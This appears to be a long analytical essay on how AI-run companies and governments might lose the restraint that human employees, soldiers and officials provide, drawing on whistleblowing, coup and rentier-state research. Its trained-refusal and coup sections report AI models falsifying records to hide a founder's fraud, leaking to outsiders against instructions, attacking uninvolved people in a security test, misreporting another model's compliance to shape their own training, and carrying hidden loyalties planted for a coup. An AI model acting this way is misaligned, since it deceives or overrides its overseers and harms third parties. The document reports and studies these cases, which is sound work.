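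These studies mostly compared different models. Copies of one model with the same instructions and information would probably share even more errors. Chen found somewhat higher correlations between models in the same provider's family than between models from different families.

### How models treat their own kind

An AI agent that sees a mistake may go along with the other agents instead of persuading them to correct it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested this by showing 12 models the unanimous wrong answers of seven other participants. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3 per cent of trials. The figure rose to 16.7 per cent when they were told that the others belonged to their own group, and fell to 7.6 per cent when they were told that the others belonged to a different one. Even a meaningless division into blue and green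 groups had an effect.

People conform more than this. In a 1990 experiment, 58 per cent followed an obviously wrong answer from their own group. But a single ally makes people much less likely to conform. In Solomon Asch's experiments, conformity fell from about 32 per cent to 5.5 per cent when one other participant gave the correct answer. For the models in Soffer and colleagues' study, a correct ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4 per cent.

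This fits what happened to the objectors in the AI consultancy, but the effect may be weaker in practice. When the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, conformity to an unlabelled majority halved and most of the group effects disappeared.

The models' loyalty also depends on what they believe about their identity. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to prefer the name of whichever model they currently took themselves to be. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues put agents from several model families into games that required a common decision, such as electing a leader. When the agents could see one another's families, they split into factions, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the factions followed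 the false ones, and without labels the factions disappeared.

Hiding the labels is therefore an easy way to improve cooperation. It would be less useful to a lender that wants its AI auditor to challenge its AI managers. Labelling the auditor as an outsider might make it less inclined to follow the managers. But Soffer and colleagues point out that when their models resisted another group, they discounted its answers without checking the facts, and a good auditor has to recognize when the managers are right.

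### A shared flaw or many narrow parts

AI-run organizations face two contrasting risks. A flaw in one model can appear in every copy, or each copy can do its own job properly while no one oversees the organization as a whole.

If the lender had 200 human underwriters, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of misjudging the incomes of seasonal workers, two of them would do so on average. If it instead used 200 copies of one model with a 1 per cent chance of the same flaw, the average would still be two, but there would be a 99 per cent chance that no copy had the flaw and a 1 per cent chance that all 200 did. If all 200 had it, no underwriter at the firm could judge seasonal workers fairly, and perhaps none could at rival lenders that use the same model.

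Once someone finds a shared flaw, it is easy to repair, because one correction can reach every copy. Harm caused together by agents that are each safe on their own is harder to trace, since the fault may lie in how managers divided the work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report on groups of agents within one organization, warns that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents".

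Measures against one risk can worsen the other. If the lender merged its copies' knowledge and gave them one plan, as Patel imagines, fewer ethical limits would get lost between jobs, but a mistake in the plan would affect everything the firm did. If the lender used different models with rival instructions and gave some of them a veto, it would recover part of what a human coalition provides. However, its decisions would be slower, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that it would get less independence than it expected.

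For everyday harms, such as unfair loans, failure to consider the overall outcome seems the more immediate danger, because researchers have already seen it in teams with ordinary business goals. A flaw shared by all the copies is worse where the damage is large and hard to reverse. In a human-run firm, some managers might notice a plan that would cause such damage in time and have their own reasons to stop it, but copies with the same blind spot would have no such reason, however many of them reviewed the plan.

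## Corporations' dependence on their employees

A manager who wins every argument about a plan still needs people to carry it out. At the human-run mortgage lender, a scheme to overcharge borrowers needs analysts to design the fees, programmers to add them to the billing system, call-centre staff to explain them and lawyers to defend them. The directors can do only what enough of these people are willing to carry out and keep quiet about. This limits the harm a firm can do, even if its directors have no scruples.

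### How employees stop or change a plan

An employee's simplest option is to refuse. If an underwriter will not approve a loan she believes is fraudulent, her manager must ask someone else, and each further refusal adds another person who knows about the scheme.

Employees can put pressure on a firm by threatening to quit, especially if many do so at once. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned to his job within five days. The staff were not protecting the public from any particular harm, and many of them owned shares that might have lost value without him. Still, the board's legal authority was not enough, because it could not run the company without a workforce.

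Workers usually strike over pay and conditions, but in 1971 building workers in Sydney struck over what they were being asked to build. The developer A. V. Jennings planned to put houses on Kelly's Bush, a patch of woodland by the harbour, and local residents asked the Builders Labourers' Federation for help. The union refused to let its members work there, and members at another Jennings site threatened to leave an office block half-finished forever as a monument to the bush. Jennings never built the houses, and the union imposed about forty similar "green bans" over the next few years.

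Employees can also report what they know after they leave, so a dishonest firm that gets rid of an objector may create a witness against itself. Erika Cheung was a junior laboratory worker at Theranos, a company that said it could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood. She resigned in 2014 after about six months, wrote to a federal regulator in 2015, and testified in 2021 at the trial of the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, whom the jury found guilty of defrauding investors.

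In 2018, employees changed Google's plans for Project Maven, a contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Fewer than one employee in twenty had signed, but many of the signatories were engineers whom Google would have found hard to replace, and newspapers had reported on the letter. Their success was limited because Google finished the work it had already agreed to do, the Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and Google dropped its pledge about weapons in 2025.

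### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They searched about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought the alleged fraud to light. These are some of the shares of cases revealed by each type of whistleblower:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
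|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Employees exposed more frauds than the financial regulator and the law firms combined. Dyck and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that staff learn about a fraud through their ordinary work, while an outsider has to go looking for it. But five out of six cases came to light in some other way. For example, the economists credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with discovering the fraud at Enron, and not Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press called the whistleblower. They may still have underestimated employees' importance, because they could not rule out that a worker had secretly tipped off the journalist or official who got the credit.

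Most employees have good reasons to stay silent. The informant remained anonymous in 45 per cent of the cases that employees exposed. Of those whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Many said they would not come forward again. A 2002 law to protect whistleblowers had no detectable effect.

Financial rewards did make employees more likely to expose fraud. When a company defrauds the American government, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Such suits are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million. Dyck and colleagues concluded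 that without such a reward, employees "seem to lose outright" by speaking up.

The sample is unavoidably limited to frauds that somebody exposed. In a later study, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, the same three economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light.

### Obedience, narrow jobs and silence

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer he gave in a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Of the 40 volunteers in the first published experiment, 26 continued to the maximum of 450 volts, although many were visibly distressed.

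Milgram's later variations are more relevant to firms. When two actors posing as volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 people continued to the end. When the volunteer had only a supporting task and somebody else gave the shocks, 37 of 40 continued. Open refusal by one employee may therefore encourage others, but most jobs in a large company are supporting tasks. The experiments are an imperfect guide to employees' behavior, partly because some volunteers suspected that the shocks were fake. Employees also have longer to think than volunteers had in an hour-long experiment, and they can talk to colleagues, but they have a salary to lose.

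Employees cannot object to a purpose they don't know about. In 1945, Tennessee Eastman employed more than 20,000 people at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that enriched uranium for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Many of the operators were young women who watched dials and adjusted knobs. Most of the workforce learned what the plant was for only after the bombing.

Wells Fargo did not need such secrecy. Its branch staff had demanding sales targets, and many met them by opening accounts customers had not asked for. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people over the practice in the five years to 2016. Some employees complained, and the Los Angeles Times described the pressure on staff in 2013, but by then thousands had taken part, and more did so later. Each false account was a small wrong, and anyone who refused to open one risked missing the target.

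### Ordinary and extreme harm

A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose that everyone who knows about a fraud has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one of them speaks up is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each insider independently has a 1 per cent chance of speaking out about a wrong, the chance that at least one does so is about 87 per cent with 200 insiders and about 5 per cent with five. The 1 per cent is only an assumption, and the Wells Fargo scandal suggests that the true figure can be much lower for small wrongs that everyone around them is committing. People's decisions also depend on one another, as they did in Milgram's experiments, so a large staff can stay silent together.

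Dependence on employees is thus a weak protection against ordinary harm. Charging an excessive fee or issuing a misleading leaflet requires little from each employee, may well be legal, and is easy to excuse. When employees do expose such practices, they often do so years after the harm began.

Employees' consciences should restrain a company much more strongly when its plan is obviously monstrous and many people must understand it to carry it out. A mortgage lender could not get its staff to poison borrowers' water. The strength of this restraint is hard to judge because few companies have tried anything comparable, but it has failed before. The German chemical company IG Farben built a factory at Auschwitz with the forced labour of prisoners, and it found the managers and engineers it needed. The state supported the project, and employees who objected had no free press or independent court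 to turn to. Employees' consciences limit extreme harm mainly where people outside the firm will listen to employees who object and protect them.

### Shops run by AI agents

A firm that replaces its staff with AI systems has fewer people who can refuse orders or report wrongdoing. Several trials give some idea of how far this replacement has gone.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius set the prices and managed the stock. It lost money, sold tungsten cubes for much less than they cost, and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

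Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and added branches in New York and London. It also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash. After Cash's arrival, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, though Anthropic thought the business might have improved in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

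People remained essential to the shop. They delivered goods and stocked the shelves, and Claudius could not make purchases without checking with a human. They also stopped Claudius from breaking the law. Claudius and Cash were about to agree to buy onions at a price fixed months in advance when an Anthropic employee told them that a 1958 American law prohibits such contracts. Claudius also offered a member of staff $10 an hour to guard the shop, well below California's minimum wage, and a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. The organization looked like degree 3 because it had an AI manager above an AI shopkeeper, but human approval of purchases kept it closer to degree 2.

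Andon Labs went further with Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. According to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company signed a three-year lease and left the rest to Luna, which advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson says its businesses have no human "decision-makers". But the two full-time workers Luna chose have contracts with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone (Fortune, 2026).

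In August 2026, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written itself, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). The shop therefore operated at degree 3 in its daily business, but not when a decision could seriously affect someone. A month later, the shop was still losing money, although its staff were content, according to *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer).

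Another of the company's agents, Mona, manages a café in Stockholm on similar terms. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Mona then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the baristas replied that the eggs would probably explode. The staff later put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the Hall of Shame. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

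A start-up called Skyfall has a more ambitious plan. Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, reports that it wants to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business, hand pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations to its AI, and double revenue within six months while gradually reducing human involvement. Its founders first tested their technology on RollerCoaster Tycoon, a theme park management game. If Skyfall buys a business and the plan works, that business would reach degree 3. In July 2026 Skyfall was still looking for a company to buy.

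None of these trials came close to degree 4, because a human-run company owned and paid for each business and could close it. But the shops' poor results are weak evidence that firms will keep needing staff. Cafés need people to make coffee, and they often lose money under human managers too. A mortgage lender, by contrast, mostly handles information, and OpenAI's mathematics project already had about 10,000 agents working under far fewer people.

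An AI-run lender would still need some people. Surveyors might visit houses, bailiffs would carry out repossessions, and technicians at another company would maintain the computers. Any of them could refuse to work, but few would see enough of the business to know when they should. The operators at Oak Ridge were in much the same position, though they were kept uninformed on purpose.

### Trained refusal in AI staff

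Developers can train AI systems to refuse harmful work. An AI underwriter that refuses to falsify a borrower's income protects the borrower as well as a human who refuses, and an employer can't pressure it by threatening its salary. It could also be more consistent than people, since a developer can test it on thousands of dishonest requests before anyone deploys it.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in a simulated case of fraud. A founder was closing his start-up and wanted to hide from the investors a $35,000 payment to himself. Each model worked on his laptop in 20 runs, with access to the company's files. DeepSeek V4 altered or created company records to hide evidence in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 did so in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. Lynch and colleagues had searched for situations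 in which models fail, and they warn against using the figures to rank models.

The differences are still important, because a dishonest owner can choose which model to employ. He can also ask the same one again. If a model agrees to falsify records 65 per cent of the time, as GPT-5.5 did here, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it agrees at least once in three attempts is

1 − 0.35³ ≈ 96 per cent.

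If a model agrees to a request only 5 per cent of the time, an owner who asks 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one agreement. If he asked 50 accountants, up to 49 of them could testify against him. If he starts a fresh copy of an AI agent after each refusal, there may be no witnesses unless someone outside the firm keeps the transcripts.

In other runs, GPT-5.5 did more than refuse. It passed information to the lawyer handling the closure, and it warned investors not to rely on the founder's figures even though he had told it to stop. OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid this. Under them, a model should refuse illegal requests but not act as "an enforcer of laws or morality". Anthropic's rules for Claude likewise favour raising concerns or declining to continue. AI staff that followed these rules would refuse like human employees, but would not leak documents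 or contact a regulator on their own initiative.

A good argument for this caution is that an AI system's false accusations could far outnumber its correct ones. Suppose it reviews 100,000 of the lender's files, of which 50 involve fraud by managers. If it detects 90 per cent of the frauds and wrongly suspects 1 per cent of the honest files, it will make 45 correct accusations and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly 96 per cent of its reports will accuse innocent people. Human staff make mistakes too, but they rarely report anyone, partly because they risk so much by doing so. A lender could send an AI's suspicions to human investigators instead of directly to the police or the press. At degree 3, however, those investigators would have to work for a regulator or another outside body, since the lender's own compliance department might also consist of AI systems.

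A model may also fail to act on what it appears to know. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) follows up a security test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people uninvolved in the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs, with the model's usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. When Järviniemi and colleagues simulated the situation, Mythos 5 often carried out an attack that it described as harmful to real people when they asked about it separately. Six of the seven models they tested this way did the same. Newer Anthropic models attacked less in a wider set of simulations, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers could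 not tell how much the models had improved.

People, too, are poor at predicting whether they will refuse a harmful order. Milgram described his experiment to 110 people, and all of them predicted that they would stop before the end. An employer therefore cannot learn by asking AI staff whether they will refuse such an order, and even watching them in a test may not settle the question.

Some models act on ethical objections by giving false reports, which would make them hard to employ. Lynch and colleagues asked AI judges to record whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused for ethical reasons. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6 per cent of calls when it was told that the truthful answer would help train future models not to refuse, and in 16.7 per cent when the training would have the opposite effect. An AI auditor that did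 this would be of little use to a regulator. When the researchers offered an explicit option to decline, Claude models usually took it, though some wrong answers remained. Giving AI staff an approved way to refuse may therefore also make them more honest.

Even reliable refusals protect people only as long as those who control the model want them to. Anyone who has an open model's weights can train it to refuse less, whereas no employer can quickly change the consciences of a whole workforce. Employees learn right and wrong mostly from families, schools and friends outside the company, while an AI-run firm's models would have learned it from their developer. If the lender rented its models from an honest developer, the models' refusals might protect borrowers from the lender. They would offer much less protection against a developer that wanted to misuse its own models.

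## States' dependence on taxpayers, officials and soldiers

A government needs many more people than a company does. Workers earn the wages it taxes, inspectors collect the money, clerks and judges apply its laws, and police officers and soldiers enforce them. No higher authority licenses a state, so its need for people may be one of the few limits on what it does to them.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

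*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, draws on states' dependence on taxpayers, officials and soldiers to argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tried to take it. In most stories of AI catastrophe, by contrast, a machine schemes to take control.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well at present.
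2. They do so partly because people control them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they cannot function without people's labour and cooperation.
3. AI systems that do the same work better or more cheaply will remove much of the need for people.
4. Competition will push companies and governments to use such systems, even if their leaders would rather not.
5. Deliberate control will then weaken too, because people enforce it partly by threatening to withhold their labour, money or obedience.
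6. So economies, cultures and states may stop serving people, although no AI system has sought power.

Implicit alignment is the tendency of an institution to serve people because it cannot function without them. Duvenaud told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom and private property turned out to be the best way to produce growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He thinks citizens' deliberate control over governments is already weak, and that North Koreans, for instance, would have changed their government long ago if they had almost any say in how their country is run.

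The fifth premise is the most doubtful. Pensioners do little paid work and hardly ever serve in armies, yet rich democracies spend more on them than on almost any other group. Their votes seem to protect them without their labour. But they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and no country has tried to run a democracy in which nearly everyone is in the pensioners' position.

### War, taxes and representation

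The best-known historical case for implicit alignment comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who studied a thousand years of European history in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). Wars cost more than rulers owned, so rulers had to take money and men from their subjects, who resisted. To avoid constant revolts, many rulers bargained, and their concessions included courts, assemblies and legal rights.

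Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years by raising money in other ways. In 1640 he needed an army to fight the Scots, could not pay for one, and had to recall Parliament. Within about a year, its members had outlawed several of his taxes and passed an act requiring Parliament to meet at least once every three years.

But rulers who need people can also coerce them. Tilly observed that where there was little trade to tax, as in Russia, rulers relied on landlords to extract soldiers and supplies by force. When the Black Death made labour scarce in the fourteenth century, wages rose and serfdom declined in England, but over the following centuries landlords in much of eastern Europe tied peasants more tightly to the land. In 1961 East Germany built a wall to keep in the workers it needed. Rulers' need for labour helps people only if they can withhold it, so the second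 premise should include this condition.

Tilly also noticed that many states that became independent after the Second World War got weapons and money from foreign allies or from selling commodities. Their rulers could build strong armies without first bargaining with their own people.

### Oil revenue and democracy

A state that lives mainly on income of this kind, such as oil revenue, is a rentier state. Several writers on AI use rentier states to predict how governments will behave once they no longer need taxes on wages. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, point out that labour taxes are governments's largest source of revenue. They borrow a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise from labour taxes, as a share of GDP:

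(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε × (1 − α)),

where *α* is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital and *ε* measures how strongly taxable wages shrink when taxes rise. If *ε* is 1, the maximum is 37.5 per cent of GDP when capital earns 40 per cent of all income, but only about 9 per cent when capital earns 90 per cent.

Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on the use of AI models to replace some of the lost revenue, and want governments to pass it before losing the incentive to look after their citizens. Only final consumers would pay it, so a government would still have some interest in people who buy AI services. That interest might be slight if most of those people were spending money the government had given them.

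Political scientists have argued for decades about whether oil revenue makes governments less democratic. In 2001, Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that oil money let their governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for larger security forces.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this kind of evidence. Their paper *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) explains that countries differ in lasting ways that researchers cannot fully measure, and that these differences might account for the pattern. For example, a badly governed country may depend on oil because it has failed to develop other industries. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, using data going back to 1800. In a 2008 draft, they reported that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated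 with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions to it.

Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They accept that there may have been no such effect before the 1970s, but find a pronounced one since about 1980. Foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments gained control of it. Oil cannot free a government from depending on taxpayers if someone else keeps the money, so there is a good reason to split the data here, even though splitting data after an unwelcome result can be a way to rescue a theory.

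The effect also depends on the kind of government that receives the money. In *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes and Political Stability*, Francesco Caselli and Andrea Tesei found that windfalls made moderately entrenched autocracies more autocratic but had almost no effect on deeply entrenched ones and none on democracies. Norway fits this pattern. It had been a parliamentary democracy for decades when companies found oil there in 1969, and it remained one. Its government puts the oil revenue into a fund and spends a small part of the fund each year.

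Norway's democracy has survived its oil windfall. This is fairly encouraging for citizens of established democracies, and it counts against any simple claim that governments stop serving people when they stop needing their taxes. But Norwegians still pay high taxes, staff the ministries and serve in the army, so Norway's experience isn't evidence that a democracy can survive having no practical need of its people.

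Rentier states can also spend generously on their citizens. Saudi Arabia gives its citizens free schooling and healthcare and does not tax their wages. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion in new spending, much of it on housing and jobs. The king did not need his subjects' taxes, but he had reason to fear a revolt. A ruler with completely reliable security forces would have less reason to spend the money.

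### Soldiers who refused

On 26 February 1917, by the Russian calendar of the time, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on crowds in Petrograd. The next morning they refused to fire again and persuaded neighbouring regiments to join them. By evening the government had lost the capital, and three days later the tsar abdicated.

Soldiers can also defeat their own generals. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving Algeria independence. De Gaulle broadcast an appeal to the troops to disobey the generals. Conscripts heard him on transistor radios, many refused to cooperate with the revolt, and it collapsed within days.

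Such refusals do not always work. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese 38th Army against protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, his army went in under other officers, and troops killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. His refusal made little difference because the government could find others who would obey.

Conscience is also only part of the explanation. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who sees coups as coordination problems within armies. Soldiers are more likely to obey whoever they expect their comrades to obey, so visible signs of control matter a great deal. De Gaulle's broadcast probably helped because each conscript knew the others had heard it too.

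Bahrain suggests what happens when a ruler does not rely on his own citizens. Its Sunni monarchy had recruited many of its police and soldiers from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen. When much of the country's Shia majority joined protests in 2011, the security forces stayed loyal and crushed the uprising, with troops from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates nearby. An army of machines could have even fewer ties to the population.

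Rulers have always had reason to fear their armies, since a force strong enough to protect them can also overthrow them. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that AI changes this problem without removing it. A government with AI forces would be more powerful, but it would depend on the AI agents and the companies that supply them. Some of the power to refuse the government would therefore move from soldiers to the suppliers' executives and engineers, who are unelected and far fewer.

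### Officials and the administration of law

An army that seizes power still needs officials to govern for it. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz seized Berlin with several thousand troops, and Hans von Seeckt, the head of the German army's troop office, would not send soldiers against them. But senior civil servants would not take Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and the trade unions called a general strike. Kapp gave up after four days.

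A ruler who needs only one official's signature can more easily get around refusals. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate affair. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. But the resignations caused a public outcry that forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

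Most official work is less dramatic, and automating it can change what a government can do long before any minister is replaced. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme used software to find people whom the government had supposedly overpaid. The software often assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight of the year. It therefore created false debts for people with irregular work, who then had to prove they did not owe the money. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 cases a year, and at its height the automated scheme handled about that many a week.

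*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that the software hid the reality of the policy from ministers, and that the scheme continued long after a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints. The second claim is plausible, since the old system could never have produced so many false debts. But government lawyers had warned early on that the scheme might need new legislation, and some staff also objected. It ended after a legal challenge. Human officials could still see the problem, but the scheme depended too little on their work for their objections to stop it.

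Robodebt was simple software under human managers, which puts it nearest to degree 2. At degree 3, AI systems would also set the rules for recovering debts, answer the complaints and write the minister's briefings. They might do all of this better than people did, but if they did it badly, fewer people would be able to find out.

### Seizing power with AI

These changes could happen without anyone planning them, but someone could also exploit them deliberately. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. Davidson discusses the paper in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

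Most directly, a head of state could use AI systems that obey him personally to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order. Someone at an AI company could also train a hidden loyalty into its models. If the company used those models to build their successors and an army bought the successors, the loyalty might spread to weapons without their commanders knowing. Alternatively, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade on a scale that would normally take a government agency.

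*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* notes that democracies now decline more often through elected leaders who gradually extend their powers than through classic coups. Such leaders still need officials to harass opponents, rewrite election rules and ignore court orders. AI officials could do this work without leaking to a newspaper or resigning in protest.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let outside experts search models for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most capable systems. If the training worked, an AI army could protect against coups better than a human one. China's leaders could replace General Xu with an officer who would obey, but if every copy of a model refused, a president could not replace one copy with a more obedient one. As with AI employees, though, the protection would last only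 until someone retrained or replaced the model.

This danger is easier to establish than gradual disempowerment because the argument for it doesn't depend on a theory of how whole societies change over time. Many people have tried to seize power, and soldiers and officials have stopped some of them by refusing to cooperate. Duvenaud expects the two dangers to combine. He thinks people will probably lose influence slowly until much of the military is automated, and then lose the rest quickly through a coup or something like it.

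### Objections to gradual disempowerment

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he presents as rough notes, Davidson agrees that states will lose an incentive to put their citizens first once citizens' labour has no economic value. But he expects this to concentrate power in some people's hands rather than take it from everyone. He guesses that if developers align AI with human wishes, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

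One of his reasons is that people will still own things. They will lose their wages, but shareholders will receive the profits of AI companies, and governments can tax any income that AI systems earn and give it to people. Duvenaud's answer, which Robert Wiblin quotes when introducing the 80,000 Hours interview, is that owning everything at the start may not be enough. The English aristocracy had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth, and kings who once had absolute power became figureheads.

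The aristocracy is a better example of gradual disempowerment than the English kings, since nobody had to confiscate its land for it to lose its position. The kings' loss of power looks more like an open takeover. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II fled the country when William of Orange invaded and much of James's army deserted.

Voters will also keep their legal rights and could elect governments that protect them. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI system that represents their political interests. Duvenaud calls aligned AI advisers the biggest reason for hope, but doubts that governments will let citizens have them. A government has good reason to stop AI systems from helping terrorists, and may then extend the ban to organizing an effective protest. Officials could end up with AI that does whatever they ask, while everyone else gets a restricted civilian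 version. Duvenaud also expects politics to become less stable if most people live on government payments, because campaigning for a larger share would be their only way to get ahead. Governments might respond by reducing citizens' influence.

Davidson finds it hardest to believe that leaders themselves would lose power, because with truthful AI advisers they would see the danger coming, and the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies are few enough to reach an agreement. Duvenaud replies that people often see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as they did before the First World War. Kulveit has asked whom a government's AI systems would serve. If they served the president personally, a republic would become something close to a dictatorship. If they served the institution, its human leaders might end up approving decisions they had no real part in making.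 Davidson asked in return why those leaders would not notice and change the systems' goals.

On this last point Davidson seems to have the stronger case, at least for leaders who can still retrain or replace their AI systems. A society in which a few dozen people keep control has avoided total disempowerment, but everyone else in it has still lost the protection that came from being useful.

Davidson also argues that people can deal with the problem as it emerges, because a gradual process gives them time to understand it and they will have AI systems to help. He would rather work on coups and power-seeking AI, where a response might come too late. But waiting is riskier for ordinary citizens than he suggests, because they may lose their means of responding when they lose their jobs. Workers can call a general strike and conscripts can refuse to fire only while employers and the army still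 need them.

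## The stake that owners and staff have in the world outside the firm

People who cannot refuse an order, or do not want to, still have to live in the world it affects. A manager at the mortgage lender might happily overcharge strangers, but she has selfish reasons to oppose a scheme that would wreck the local economy, because she owns a house in the region and keeps her savings in a bank. The people at the top also breathe the same air as everyone else, have children and fear prison, so their stake in the world restrains them directly, whereas refusals by staff restrain them only because they need help.

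An Arbital article argues that companies differ from paperclip maximizers because they consist entirely of people, who might object to being turned into paperclips. The article acknowledges that tobacco companies have sometimes behaved like psychopaths towards outsiders, and that a board could somehow end up pressing a button that destroyed everyone, including the directors. But companies rarely pursue an aim that goes against the personal interests of every executive, employee and shareholder at once.

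The early history of the chemical company DuPont gives some idea of how the restraint works. Éleuthère Irénée du Pont began building gunpowder mills in Delaware in 1802 and built his family's house overlooking them. Each mill had three thick stone walls, a light roof and a light fourth wall facing the river, so that an explosion would blow out over the water. He also had commercial reasons to limit the damage. Explosions still killed many workers, as well as his son Alexis in 1857. In the 1920s the same company manufactured a lead additive for petrol, which harmed far more people, but slowly.

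### Olson's stationary bandit

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson explained when a ruler's stake in a territory is large enough to affect how he treats it. He compared roving bandits, who take everything and move on, with a stationary bandit who controls one territory. The stationary bandit gets more by taking a regular share, because people who expect to keep some of their output go on producing. He also gains by paying for roads and public order. If he takes half of all output, any spending that raises output by more than twice its cost makes him richer. A bandit who expects to lose the territory soon has no such reason to limit what he takes.

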